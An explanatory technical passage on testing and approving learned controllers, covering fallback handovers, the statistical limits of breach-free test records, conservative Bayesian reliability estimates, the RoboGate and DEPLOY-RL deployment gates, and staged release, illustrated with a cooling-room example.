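To find states the fallback cannot recover from, the tester can start it directly from many combinations of temperature, load and equipment state, and record whether it recovers. The checker must switch to the fallback while the process is still in a state the fallback can recover from. Jäger and colleagues calculated the set of recoverable states mathematically for their robot. The calculation took about 100 minutes of computing time for one fallback controller.

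A handover between two fallbacks also failed. The first could recover from larger deviations and the second drove faster, so the checker started with the first and switched to the second to shorten the recovery. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, each fallback alone kept the real robot within 1 m. With both, the robot breached that limit 3 times in 43 interventions, each time when the checker switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. The problem appeared only on the real robot; ten simulated runs with both fallbacks had stayed within 0.89 m. Every extra fallback adds handovers that need their own tests.

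### Settled when control changes hands

The process should be well within its limits before the learned controller takes over again. A room at 26.8 °C is within its limit, but too close to it for control to be handed back.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) includes the state at handover in the acceptance test. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180° and continues forwards. This maneuver is a possible last resort when braking can't prevent a collision. Language-model agents had tuned the controller's schedule of steering, throttle and brake commands, and its reported success rate was 90.11% under its development conditions.

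The new test requires the car's heading to change by 170° to 190° while the controller is active. The car must also have almost stopped rotating and sliding during the last half second before handover, with at most 20° a second of rotation and at most 15° between its heading and its direction of travel.

A J-turn has to take the car outside its stability envelope, the range of motion in which it stays stable without active control. In 98 simulated runs under development conditions, the sideways slide reached about five times the envelope's limit. Requiring the car to stay inside the envelope would be a simpler test, but it would reject the manoeuvre. A hard constraint doesn't allow for leaving the limit and recovering, since a room that reaches 27 °C has had a breach however well it settles afterwards.

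Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials, one for each combination of four weather conditions, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds, three heading angles for ending the spin, day or night, and three follow-up times. The vehicle completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%) and met both requirements in 195 (16.9%). In the other 20, it had turned far enough but was still rotating or sliding at handover. In the trials where it failed to complete the turn, it turned too little in 666 and too much in 271.

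The drop from 90.11% to 16.9% overstates the problem, because reverse speed and the heading angle for ending the spin are settings of the controller itself, and many trials used settings that nobody would install. Six of the twelve combinations of these settings never passed, while the best passed 56.2% of its trials. The grid also gives each condition equal weight, so 16.9% doesn't predict the success rate on the road. However, no trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. The state at the start of a handover seems to matter as much as the state at the end.

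The choice of test also changed which settings looked best. The simulator's built-in score measured the heading over the whole run, including the time after handover, and counted anything within 25° of a half turn as a pass. By this score, the best settings were the fastest reverse speed and the latest end to the spin, with 54.2% of trials passing. None of those 96 trials passed the stricter test, because the cars typically turned only 158° while the controller was active and coasted to 180° afterwards.

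In two J-turns at a low speed chosen from the simulations, a real car rotated by 179.3° and 170.7°. The simulated forces were less believable, because sideways acceleration reached 4.9 times gravity, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the car's rotation than about the loads on it.

### When the fallback is the weak part

The fallback needs the same tests as the controller it replaces, even though operators tend to trust it because it is simple and familiar. A controller-tuning experiment in *A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard* (Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani, 2026) shows why.

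The task was to push a peg into a socket in a two-dimensional simulation. The controller had a fixed structure with 14 adjustable numbers, which an automatic search tuned in eight independent runs with different seeds. The search was not reinforcement learning, but the acceptance problem is the same. The controller breached a constraint if it applied too much contact force or torque, or left the workspace. The simulator recorded breaches separately from whether the peg went in.

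The nominal and development sets of conditions were used for tuning, while the stress set was held back. In each successive set, the socket could be further out of line, the friction was higher and the gap around the peg was smaller.

For each seed, Kimiaei and colleagues screened 13 candidates on 64 nominal and 64 development scenarios. A candidate was eligible if, in each set, it had breaches in at most 5% of scenarios and failed where a fixed reference controller succeeded in no more than 3% of scenarios. They froze the lowest-cost eligible candidate and validated it on 512 new scenarios of each kind, using upper confidence bounds. If no candidate passed, the procedure installed the fixed reference controller. Seven seeds produced an accepted controller, and in the eighth no candidate passed screening.

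The final test had 400 new scenarios per seed for each set of conditions.

| Controllers | Completed, development | Completed, stress | Breaches, stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed for all eight seeds | 97.78% | 58.00% | 70 of 3,200 |
| Seven tuned controllers | 99.0% | 62.0% | 2 of 2,800 |
| Eighth seed (fixed reference) | 89.5% | 29.8% | 68 of 400 |

The tuned controllers mostly stayed safe when they could no longer do the task. They failed to insert the peg in over a third of the stress runs, yet six of the seven controllers had no breach and the other had two. The fixed reference lost much more of its task performance and had a breach in 17% of its runs. The overall breach rate of 2.19% averages the two groups, so it is too high for the tuned controllers and too low for the reference. Alignment, friction and clearance all changed together, so the experiment would have to be repeated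 raising one at a time to show which of them the reference couldn't handle.

The reference controller, which served as the fallback, had no breaches in the earlier tests, which comprised 3,200 nominal and 3,200 development runs. Under stress, it had breaches in 20.69% of scenarios across all eight seeds. The validation stage limited the reference's breach rate only under nominal and development conditions. The procedure also skipped that stage when no candidate passed screening, which was the one case where the fallback was needed.

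The handover also went wrong for the eighth seed, when the original program installed a different controller from the intended reference. Kimiaei and colleagues found the mistake and replaced the results with those already measured for the intended controller. The two controllers had similar breach rates under stress (21.28% and 20.69% across all seeds), so the mistake would have been hard to detect from the breach count. An acceptance test should deliberately trigger the rejection path and check which controller is installed.

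Conventional cooling control also has weaknesses. In *LC-Opt*, the rule-based baseline wasted cooling on idle equipment, and temperatures went out of range in both the overcooled and the undercooled areas. The thermostat in the cooling room should therefore be tested on every held-out day, in every stress scenario and at every step of the graded tests, as well as from the states in which it might take over. It already fails with a five-minute command delay at 80 kW. Starting the cooling at 22 °C instead of 24 °C would keep the peak at 26.8 °C, but would use more electricity whenever the thermostat is in control.

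## Why is a low breach count weak proof of safety?

If the learned controller, its checker and the thermostat together complete 1,092 test days without a breach, the operator can claim less than one breach day a year with 95% confidence. Some hazards require rates thousands of times lower, and confirming those may take more testing than is practical. The claim also depends on assumptions about the test, and if one is false, the true breach rate can be many times higher than the claimed limit.

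### Rates too low to test

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated what it would take to test software to this standard. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. By the clean-record formula, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $10^{-7}$ per hour takes about 3,400 years of testing without a failure, and showing that it is below $10^{-9}$ takes about 342,000 years.

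Extrapolating from past progress doesn't remove the need for very long tests. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running. A breach rate that falls from one retrained controller to the next is the same kind of trend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) likewise argue against basing safety claims for self-driving cars on the falling rate at which human drivers take over, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

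Another idea is to split the target between two systems. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain had a target of $10^{-7}$ failures per demand, with $10^{-3}$ for the software-based primary system and $10^{-4}$ for a hardwired secondary one. The product of these rates, $10^{-7}$, is the combined failure rate only if the two systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't establish independence between separately written programs at such low failure rates. In the cooling room, if the learned controller and the thermostat each fail on 1% of days, both fail on 0.01% of days if the failures are independent. If the same heatwaves cause both to fail, the figure is 1%.

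Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can rule out even very low failure rates when a system is slow and a computer can test it quickly. They set this exception aside because real-time systems such as flight controls need ten or more decisions a second. The cooling controller needs one a minute, and its simulator runs a day in a second. Ruling out a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour would take about two weeks on one computer, and ruling out $10^{-9}$ would take about the same time on a hundred computers.

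In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing, redundancy and good engineering practice each have limits, and that even together they fell far short of what some real systems needed. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment is right, including the "oracle" that decides whether a run has failed. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. What a tester can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

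### An even chance of another clean run

The uniform prior gave a chance of $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$ that $n$ clean days will be followed by $m$ more. Setting $m$ equal to $n$ gives

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

which is barely more than one half. After 1,092 clean days, the chance that the next 1,092 are also clean is 50.02%. A longer test doesn't improve these odds, because the period ahead grows with it. For a 95% chance, the record has to be about 19 times as long as the period it is meant to cover.

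That matters when many sites use the same controller. Twenty cooling rooms running for ten years add up to 73,000 room-days, so we would need about 1.39 million clean test days to establish a 95% chance of no breach in any of them. The simulator could run those in 16 days.

The even chance depends on the prior, though. Jeffreys' prior gives about 71%. A record with no failures contains so little information about very low rates that two reasonable priors give quite different forecasts.

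### The worst prior the assessor can't rule out

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking the assessor for only a partial prior that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the breach rate is at most 0.01%". Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the controller's safety after the test.

Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and let $p_0$ be the permitted rate. With no failures, the worst prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p_0$. A good controller is then as likely as possible to have had a breach by now, and a bad one is as likely as possible to have escaped. After $n$ clean days, the confidence that the controller meets the limit is at least

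$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}.$$

For the cooling room, take a limit of 1% of days and a goal of 0.01%.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Clean days for 95% confidence in the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 10% | 517 |

The ordinary clean-record test needs 299, so the conservative method can require less testing or more, depending on the assessor's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. By the classical calculation, showing with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers takes 275 million fatality-free miles. Under the conservative method, an assessor already 90% confident that the car meets an engineering goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one only 10% confident needs 476 million.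 No amount of testing under this method supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

A single failure greatly increases the evidence the method requires. With one fatality on record, supporting a rate of $4.12\times10^{-9}$ per mile took 3.88 billion miles, against 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. The assessor had assumed only that the true rate couldn't be below $10^{-15}$, so under the worst prior a good car is almost perfect and would hardly ever have had that accident. In the cooling room, with 90% prior confidence and a lowest possible rate of one in a million, a single breach raises the requirement from 76 days to about 990, while the ordinary test's requirement rises from 299 days to 473.

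### Clean runs with a shared cause

With fresh seeds and full resets, one simulated day can't affect the next. But all the days share a simulator, a weather generator and a script that counts breaches, and a fault in any of these can hide breaches on every day. For example, the script might read a temperature signal that never goes above 26.9 °C.

Even a small suspicion of such a fault limits what a long record can show. Suppose the tester starts with three possibilities:

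- The controller is good, with a breach on 0.01% of days (90% likely).
- The controller is bad, with a breach on 1% of days, and the script works (9%).
- The controller is equally bad, and the script never reports a breach (1%).

| Clean days reported | Probability that the controller is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 299 | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% |

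The first few hundred days without a reported breach practically rule out a bad controller with a working script. As the record grows longer, the absence of reported breaches increasingly suggests that the script is broken, because even the good controller should have about ten breaches in 100,000 days.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, proved a general version of this using a model in which each test's outcome can depend on the one before. If the assessor gives any weight to the possibility that tests are positively correlated, worst-case confidence rises with the first clean runs, then falls towards zero. They name as possible causes tests that happen to be easy and an oracle that misses failures.

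Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider a system that passes 100,000 tests without a failure and has an engineering goal of a 0.001% failure rate. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim a failure rate below 0.0047% with 99% confidence. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence, that bound rises to 10%. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that real tests are usually this misleading. But it does mean that the tester has to rule out shared faults by some means other than running more tests.

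An isolated failure followed by a long clean run can help, because it is evidence against the worst kind of correlation, in which all the tests pass or fail together. The cooling team can get part of this benefit by deliberately running a controller that leaves the cooling off. If the script doesn't report a breach, it is broken. This checks the script but not the weather generator, which could still be producing only easy days.

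### Service conditions unlike the test

The breach rate depends on how common each condition is, as with the stress-scenario pack. If a controller breaches the limit only on days above 35 °C, and such days make up 0.5% of the test but 3% of service, its breach rate in service will be six times its rate in the test.

If the mismatch between test and service conditions has a known limit, the tester can correct for it. When no condition is more than six times as common in service as in the test, the breach rate in service can't be more than six times the test rate, so a bound of 0.27% becomes 1.6%. No such limit exists for a condition the simulator never generates. If 2% of service days have such a condition, all of them could have a breach, and the 0.27% bound rises to about 2.3%. More test days without a breach can bring that bound closer to 2% but never below it.

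### A simulator unlike the plant

The delivery robot in the handover tests had no breaches in 4,000 runs on a simple model, then strayed more than 11 m from its path in reality. In the cooling room, a clean breach count would not reveal a similar risk, but the daily peak temperatures might. If 1,000 simulated days have no breaches but the temperature peaks between 26.7 °C and the 27 °C limit on 40 of them, the breach count supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of days with a breach. If the real room runs 0.3 °C warmer than the simulated one, however, roughly 4% of days will have a breach.

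To estimate the simulator's error, the team can simulate days on which the thermostat ran the real room and compare the simulated and measured peak temperatures. If the simulator is sometimes 0.3 °C too cool, the acceptance test should use a limit of 26.7 °C. That margin covers the errors seen under the thermostat, but a new controller may take the room into states the thermostat never reached, where the error could be larger.

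Some recent work tries to carry a guarantee from a simple model to the full system mathematically. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, train a drone controller on a model in which the drone takes up any commanded tilt instantly. On the full system, a conventional low-level controller makes the drone follow those commands with some error. If the trained controller stays safe in the simple model with probability at least $1-\delta$, the full system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

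$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tracking error, $\alpha$ is the share of the error left after each step, and $D$ is the total change in the commands during the run. $\beta$ measures how much of each change turns into new error, and $L$ measures how strongly an error alters the probabilities for the next state. Faster tracking and smoother commands therefore preserve more of the guarantee, and the drone simulation was consistent with this.

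Getting a useful number from the bound is harder for the cooling room. A simple model might assume that the units deliver the commanded power at once, when they actually close half the gap between current and commanded power each minute ($\alpha=\beta=0.5$). If the room temperature also fluctuates at random by about 0.1 °C a minute, $L$ is about 0.04 per kilowatt. A day on which the commands change by 100 kW in total then subtracts 4 from the probability, which leaves no guarantee at all. The commands could change by only 0.025 kW in total over the day if the bound were to subtract no more than 0.001. The bound is so loose because it penalises any detectable difference between the two models, even when the room is at a harmless 23 °C.

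The theorem also assumes that the two models behave identically once the tilt, or the cooling power, matches its command. It therefore covers slow cooling units but not a simulator with the wrong heat capacity for the room.

### A controller that changed after its test

Strictly speaking, a retrained controller has no test record. An assessor may still have reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much that belief adds to the case for safety. In their example, version A has completed the 69 million clean miles it needed, and the company now wants to make the same claim for version B.

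| Confidence that B is no less safe than A | Further clean miles needed for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, B needs more miles than A needed from scratch. The assessor began 90% confident that A was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles with A increase the number B needs, because an extremely long clean record suggests that A was almost perfect, which makes it easier to believe that B is worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

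For a controller tested in simulation, it makes sense to test the new version in full, since simulating 299 days takes five minutes. The calculation is more useful for evidence from real operation, which can't be repeated so quickly. An operator who retrains daily would need a very good reason to be 99% confident that each new version is no worse. That is hard to assume, given that the landing controller's success rate fell after a further million training steps.

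### Days on which nothing could go wrong

On a mild day with a light load, almost any controller keeps the room below 27 °C, so a breach-free record made up mostly of such days shows little about the controller. Suppose the hazardous condition is a cooling-unit failure under heavy load, and three controllers each complete 1,000 days without a breach.

| Days with the hazardous condition | 95% upper bound, all days | 95% upper bound, hazardous days |
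|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The first controller could breach the limit on almost half of hazardous days. If its true rate on those days were 10%, it would still have a 59% chance of going five of them without a breach. The overall bound of 0.3% holds as long as hazardous days stay at 0.5% of the total. But if an ageing cooling unit causes 30 hazardous days in one summer, a controller with that 10% rate has a 96% chance of at least one breach.

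The test report should therefore list exposure next to the breach count. The tester should measure exposure by outside conditions such as load, weather and equipment faults, not by how often the room came close to 27 °C. A controller that holds the room at 23 °C through every failure rarely approaches the limit because it works well, and measuring by closeness to the limit would make it look barely tested.

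Another check is to run a deliberately poor controller on the same 1,000 days, such as one that reacts half an hour late. If it also has no breaches, the days were not demanding enough to distinguish good controllers from bad ones. The rare conditions that would do so belong in the stress-scenario pack.

### Records that leave out the kind of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that cautious statistics can fail to make up for incomplete records. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, much like the checker in the cooling room. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They compare two assessors who use conservative Bayesian inference, one whose log gives the kind of each failure and one whose log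 gives only the number of failures.

With no failures, the two assessors need the same number of clean decisions, but after one failure they need different numbers. In an example with about $9\times10^{11}$ clean decisions before the failure, the assessor who knows which kind of error it was needs roughly $10^{13}$ more to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as the other assessor. If the first assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of error, no number of clean decisions is enough.

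So the assessor with less information ends up more confident. This again comes from using the worst prior. Someone who knows that the monitor missed a danger has to consider that good monitors might almost never do that, which would mean this one is probably bad. Someone who knows only that "a failure" occurred can't draw that conclusion. Each calculation is conservative for its own data, but the one based on the coarser log can still be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the lowest.

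The example uses extreme targets, described as illustrative, and the gap is much smaller for modest ones. In the cooling room, suppose each of the two hard constraints has a lowest possible breach rate of one in a million, with the same 90% prior confidence as before. After one breach, meeting the 1% limit takes about 920 days if the log doesn't record which constraint failed and about 1,000 if it does. Without a lowest rate for each constraint separately, confidence never recovers here either. Logging which constraint failed takes no extra work in a simulator, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

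### Modest targets and evidence from design

The classic limit on reliability testing applies to failure rates lower than most industrial processes need. One breach a year is about $10^{-4}$ per hour, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that breaches occur on fewer than 1% of days takes 299 days without a breach, or about five minutes of simulation. Showing the same for 0.1% of days takes 2,995 days, or about fifty minutes.

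Mistakes in the test also matter less when the target is modest. If the simulator leaves out a condition that occurs on one day in 10,000, the omission adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the breach rate. That is negligible for a limit of 1%, but for a limit of $10^{-7}$ it could make the true rate a thousand times the limit. So a claim of 1% or 0.1% is reasonable when the test days match service, the simulator's errors are smaller than the margins the controller keeps, and an occasional breach is tolerable. If one breach could kill someone, a breach rate of 0.1% of days is unsafe even when the test has established it well.

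Evidence from design or formal verification can reduce the testing needed, as in the drop from 299 days to 76. This saves 223 days on the real plant but less than four minutes in a simulator, so prior evidence is most valuable where testing is slow. It can also help with the shared-cause problem, because an endless clean record could come from a system with no faults rather than from a shared cause. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is initially 70% confident that a system is fault-free, with a 5% doubt about independence, ends up about 93% confident after a very long clean test, so confidence no longer collapses, though it never reaches 95%.

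That kind of confidence is hard to justify for a neural network. It is easier to justify for the simpler parts around it, such as the check on each action or the rule that switches to the fallback. Zhao and colleagues suggest the same for self-driving cars, whose emergency-stop systems may not need machine learning. The evidence must apply to the exact version in use and must not come from the same test runs. A proof about a safety filter also holds only if its model of the plant is valid.

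This confidence is hard to quantify. Zhao and colleagues would start from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to have no safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects such figures, including how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without this data, 90% is mostly a judgement, so the operator should repeat the calculation with 50% and 10%.

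Littlewood and Strigini argue that even engineers who consider probabilities for design faults a waste of effort, and would rather rely on good practice alone, need some idea of which practices lead to fewer accidents in order to choose between them. When the evidence can't support the required rate, they see three honest options: to use the system with limited confidence, not to use it, or to openly set a less strict requirement, at least for its early years. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which more testing can't settle.

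## What rule should turn the evidence into a decision to deploy?

By now the operator of the cooling room may have a breach count from random days, results from a stress-scenario pack, failures found by a search and a record of handovers to the thermostat. A deployment rule, often called a gate, defines which results lead to approval. The team has to set this rule before testing, just as it does the rule for counting breaches. Two gates published in 2026 are very different.

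### Five thresholds at once

RoboGate, Kim's test framework for robot arms that pick up and place objects, approves a controller only if it meets all five of the framework's thresholds. Two of these thresholds compare the controller with a baseline.

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | at least 92% |
| Average cycle time | at most 1.1 times the baseline's |
| Collisions | none |
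| Dropped objects | at most 3% |
| Missed grasps | at most 1.2 times the baseline's rate |

How strict the "no collisions" threshold is depends on the number of runs, even though it sounds like the strictest of the five. RoboGate's standard suite has 68 scenarios. If they were random draws from service, a controller that collides in 1% of runs would have a 50% chance of passing, and a pass would rule out only collision rates above 4.3%, at 95% confidence. Over 10,000 runs, the same threshold would reject a controller that collides on average once in 10,000 runs 63% of the time. A gate that allows no breaches therefore has to fix the number of runs so that its strictness is known.

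The test conditions matter too. The baseline, a scripted controller, completed all 68 scenarios without a collision. In the 20,000 runs that Kim used to map the failure boundary, a scripted controller on the same type of arm had about 2,100 collisions. The suite must be much easier than the wider range of weights, frictions and obstacles, because a controller with a 10% collision rate would almost never complete 68 runs without a collision.

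The other thresholds make no allowance for chance either. A controller with a true success rate of 90% would reach 92% on 68 runs about 31% of the time. The missed-grasp threshold is 1.2 times the baseline's result, which makes it zero because the baseline missed no grasps on this suite. A single missed grasp therefore fails a controller, even though the first threshold allows several failures.

Requiring all five thresholds at once is still a good idea. Kim tested seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. None completed any scenario, but three had no collisions and would have passed a safety-only gate. One of those three had succeeded in 97.65% of episodes in a different simulator.

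RoboGate also combines its measures into a score out of 100, which is less suitable for deciding whether to deploy because good performance elsewhere shouldn't make up for breaching a hard constraint. A controller that collides loses 25 points and can still score 75, one point below the scripted baseline. The model with the 97.65% record scored 49 without picking anything up.

Requiring a controller to pass every test also means that the operator doesn't have to divide the permitted error among the tests, as it must when it wants to keep whichever individual claims succeed. If one of the claims is false, the controller can be approved only if it passes that claim's test by luck. A test at 95% confidence limits this chance to 5%, and the other tests can only reduce the chance of approval. The disadvantage is more false rejections, because a good controller has more chances to fail by bad luck.

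### A contract and three answers

DEPLOY-RL, the framework that Jang and colleagues tested on papermaking, starts with a written deployment contract. It has four parts:

- the distribution of conditions the controller must handle, here 70% normal and 30% stress
- the highest acceptable share of scenarios that fail, $\epsilon$, here 5%
- the permitted chance of a wrong approval, $\alpha$, here 10%
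- the fallback controller, which takes over if the gate abstains.

Writing these down before the test is the most useful part of the method, since a claim of safety means little without the conditions it covers. The definition of failure is less suitable for hard constraints. A scenario fails when the score

$$f = 1-(0.5\,v+0.3\,C+0.2\,t)$$

falls below 0.8, where $v$ is the violation rate, $C$ a measure of the worst outcomes and $t$ the recovery time as a share of the episode. If $v$ is the share of time steps in breach, a controller could spend 10% of a scenario in breach, with $C$ at 0.3 and $t$ at 0.1, and still score 0.84. For the cooling room, the operator would have to replace this score with a simple rule that any breach is a failure.

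### How the conformal bound works

Running a full test on every policy can be slow, so DEPLOY-RL predicts from a smaller number of runs whether a policy is safe. It then adds a safety margin based on how wrong such predictions have been for other policies. This use of past errors comes from a family of methods called conformal prediction. Jang and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. For each policy, a search runs simulations near the boundary between success and failure, about 152 on average, and summarises the results in a few numbers.
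2. A small neural network, the certifier, turns that summary into a predicted risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. It learned to do this from 200 separate policies.
3. Another 500 policies form the calibration set. Each runs on fresh scenarios from the contract and gets the label $y=1$ (unsafe) if more than 5% of them fail, or $y=0$ (safe) otherwise.
4. Each calibration policy gets an error score $s=\max(0,\,y-\hat p)$. Safe policies score 0. An unsafe one scores $1-\hat p$, which is large if the certifier thought it was safe.
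5. The margin $q$ is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores, because $0.9\times 501$ rounds up to 451.
6. The gate deploys a new policy if $\hat p+q\le 0.05$, rejects it if $\hat p>0.05$, and otherwise abstains.

The labels in step 3 have to come from fresh scenarios because the search in step 1 runs too many difficult ones.

Suppose 100 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe. The certifier gives 60 of them a risk of 0.99, so they score 0.01, and underestimates the risk of the other 40, which score much higher. From lowest to highest, the scores are 400 zeros, 60 scores of 0.01 and the 40 large scores. The 451st is 0.01, so $q=0.01$. The gate deploys a new policy with a predicted risk of 0.03, abstains on one with 0.045 and rejects one with 0.2. If the certifier had underestimated the risk of 60 unsafe policies instead of 40, the 451st score would have been large, and the gate could not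 have deployed anything.

If the new policy comes from the same source as the calibration policies, its error score is equally likely to have any rank among the 501 scores, so it exceeds $q$ at most 10% of the time. The gate deploys a policy only if $\hat p\le 0.05-q$. If that policy is unsafe, its error score is at least $0.95+q$, which is above $q$. This guarantees that the probability of a new policy being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%.

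### The reported results

In tests on papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing gate in the main comparison. DEPLOY-RL also reached a definite verdict on more policies, 88.6% compared with 79.8%. A second comparison set every method to reach a verdict on 85% of policies and included a stronger competitor that the main comparison had left out. There, 4.8% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe, compared with 7.2% for that competitor. DEPLOY-RL's unsafe rate was therefore a third lower than the stronger competitor's, rather than about half as in the main comparison.

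Removing the option to abstain raised the unsafe share to 16.4%, a larger increase than from removing the boundary search or the weighting by contract conditions. But the safety of abstaining depends on the controller that takes over. Jang and colleagues use a cautious version of robust model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead while allowing for errors in its model. The ordinary version had an unsafe share of 11.2% in the main comparison, more than twice DEPLOY-RL's.

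The results got worse when conditions departed from the contract.

| Test conditions | Unsafe share of deployed policies |
|---|---|
| As in the contract | 4.4% |
| 10% departure | 7.2% |
| 30% departure | 19.4% |
| 30% departure, with repeated recalibration | 9.2% |
| Certifier moved to a different process | 12–15% |

Recalibration only halved the damage from a 30% departure. It also requires someone to notice the change and collect labels under the new conditions. Until then, the operator is using a gate whose approvals are wrong nearly one time in five.

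### What the 10% guarantee covers

The guarantee and the reported results measure different things. The guarantee limits the joint probability that a policy is unsafe and the gate deploys it. The 4.4% is the share of unsafe policies among those deployed, which is a conditional probability:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{deployed})=\frac{\Pr(\text{deployed and unsafe})}{\Pr(\text{deployed})}.$$

If the gate deploys half of all candidates, a guarantee that limits the probability of a candidate being both unsafe and deployed to 10% still allows 20% of deployed policies to be unsafe. If the gate deploys one in ten, every deployed policy could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. An operator about to install a controller needs the probability that a deployed policy is unsafe, which the guarantee doesn't limit.

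Jang and colleagues don't report how many candidates were deployed, only that 88.6% were either deployed or rejected. The probability that a candidate in their main test was both deployed and unsafe was therefore at most 3.9% ($0.044\times0.886$), well within the guarantee. We can't tell whether the guarantee failed with a 30% departure from the contract, because a 19.4% unsafe share would still satisfy it if the gate deployed no more than about half of the candidates.

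A gate can also meet the guarantee without distinguishing safe policies from unsafe ones. If at most 49 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, at least 451 scores are zero and the margin is also zero, whatever the certifier predicts. A certifier that predicts every policy is safe would then approve them all and still satisfy the 10% limit, because few candidates were unsafe.

The second difficulty is exchangeability, the assumption that the candidate is like a random draw from the calibration pool. Picking the best of several candidates violates this assumption. Suppose 5% of policies in the pool are unsafe, but the certifier predicts a lower risk for them than for any good policy. A random candidate has a 5% chance of being one of these. If a supplier trains twenty policies and submits the one with the lowest predicted risk, the chance rises to 64% ($1-0.95^{20}$). This is a worst case,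 but choosing the candidate that saves the most electricity could have a similar effect, since a cooling controller often saves more by running the room closer to its limit.

One remedy is to calibrate on selected policies too. The team would train policies in groups of twenty, pick the best from each group in the same way and calibrate only on those. The 500 policies would then yield 25 for calibration, half the minimum of 50 that Jang and colleagues recommend. A new training method or a different simulator would also break exchangeability and require a new calibration set.

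### Testing the candidate directly

If the permitted failure rate is 5%, the tester can use a much simpler rule. The tester runs the frozen candidate on 152 random scenarios from the contract, the same number that DEPLOY-RL uses for its search, and approves it if it fails no more than three. A policy with a true failure rate above 5% has at most about a 5% chance of passing. The chance is 93% for a policy with a true failure rate of 1%, and 64% for one with a rate of 2%.

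This limit applies to each policy separately. It still holds if the team picked the best of twenty policies, as long as it made that choice before the 152 runs. The test also needs no certifier or calibration set. A calibration set of 500 policies, each run on 500 scenarios, would take 250,000 runs. The study's list of competing methods doesn't appear to include this test, so its results don't show that DEPLOY-RL is better than the test.

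The boundary search still helps engineers see where a policy starts to fail. A direct test of the candidate seems better for deciding whether to deploy, whenever the simulator can run it, and the test conditions should come from the contract.

### Release in stages

A controller that has passed in simulation has not yet run the real plant. Staged release gives it control gradually, to limit the damage from any fault the simulator missed.

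In the first stage, shadow operation, the thermostat still runs the room and the learned controller only logs the actions it would have taken. This can reveal missing data, slow responses and conditions outside the tested range, but not how those actions would have affected the room. Suppose the controller proposes 30 kW of cooling against a 60 kW load while the thermostat is running both units at full power. The room cools, although the proposed action would have let it warm, so the temperature the controller reads a minute later doesn't reflect its own action.

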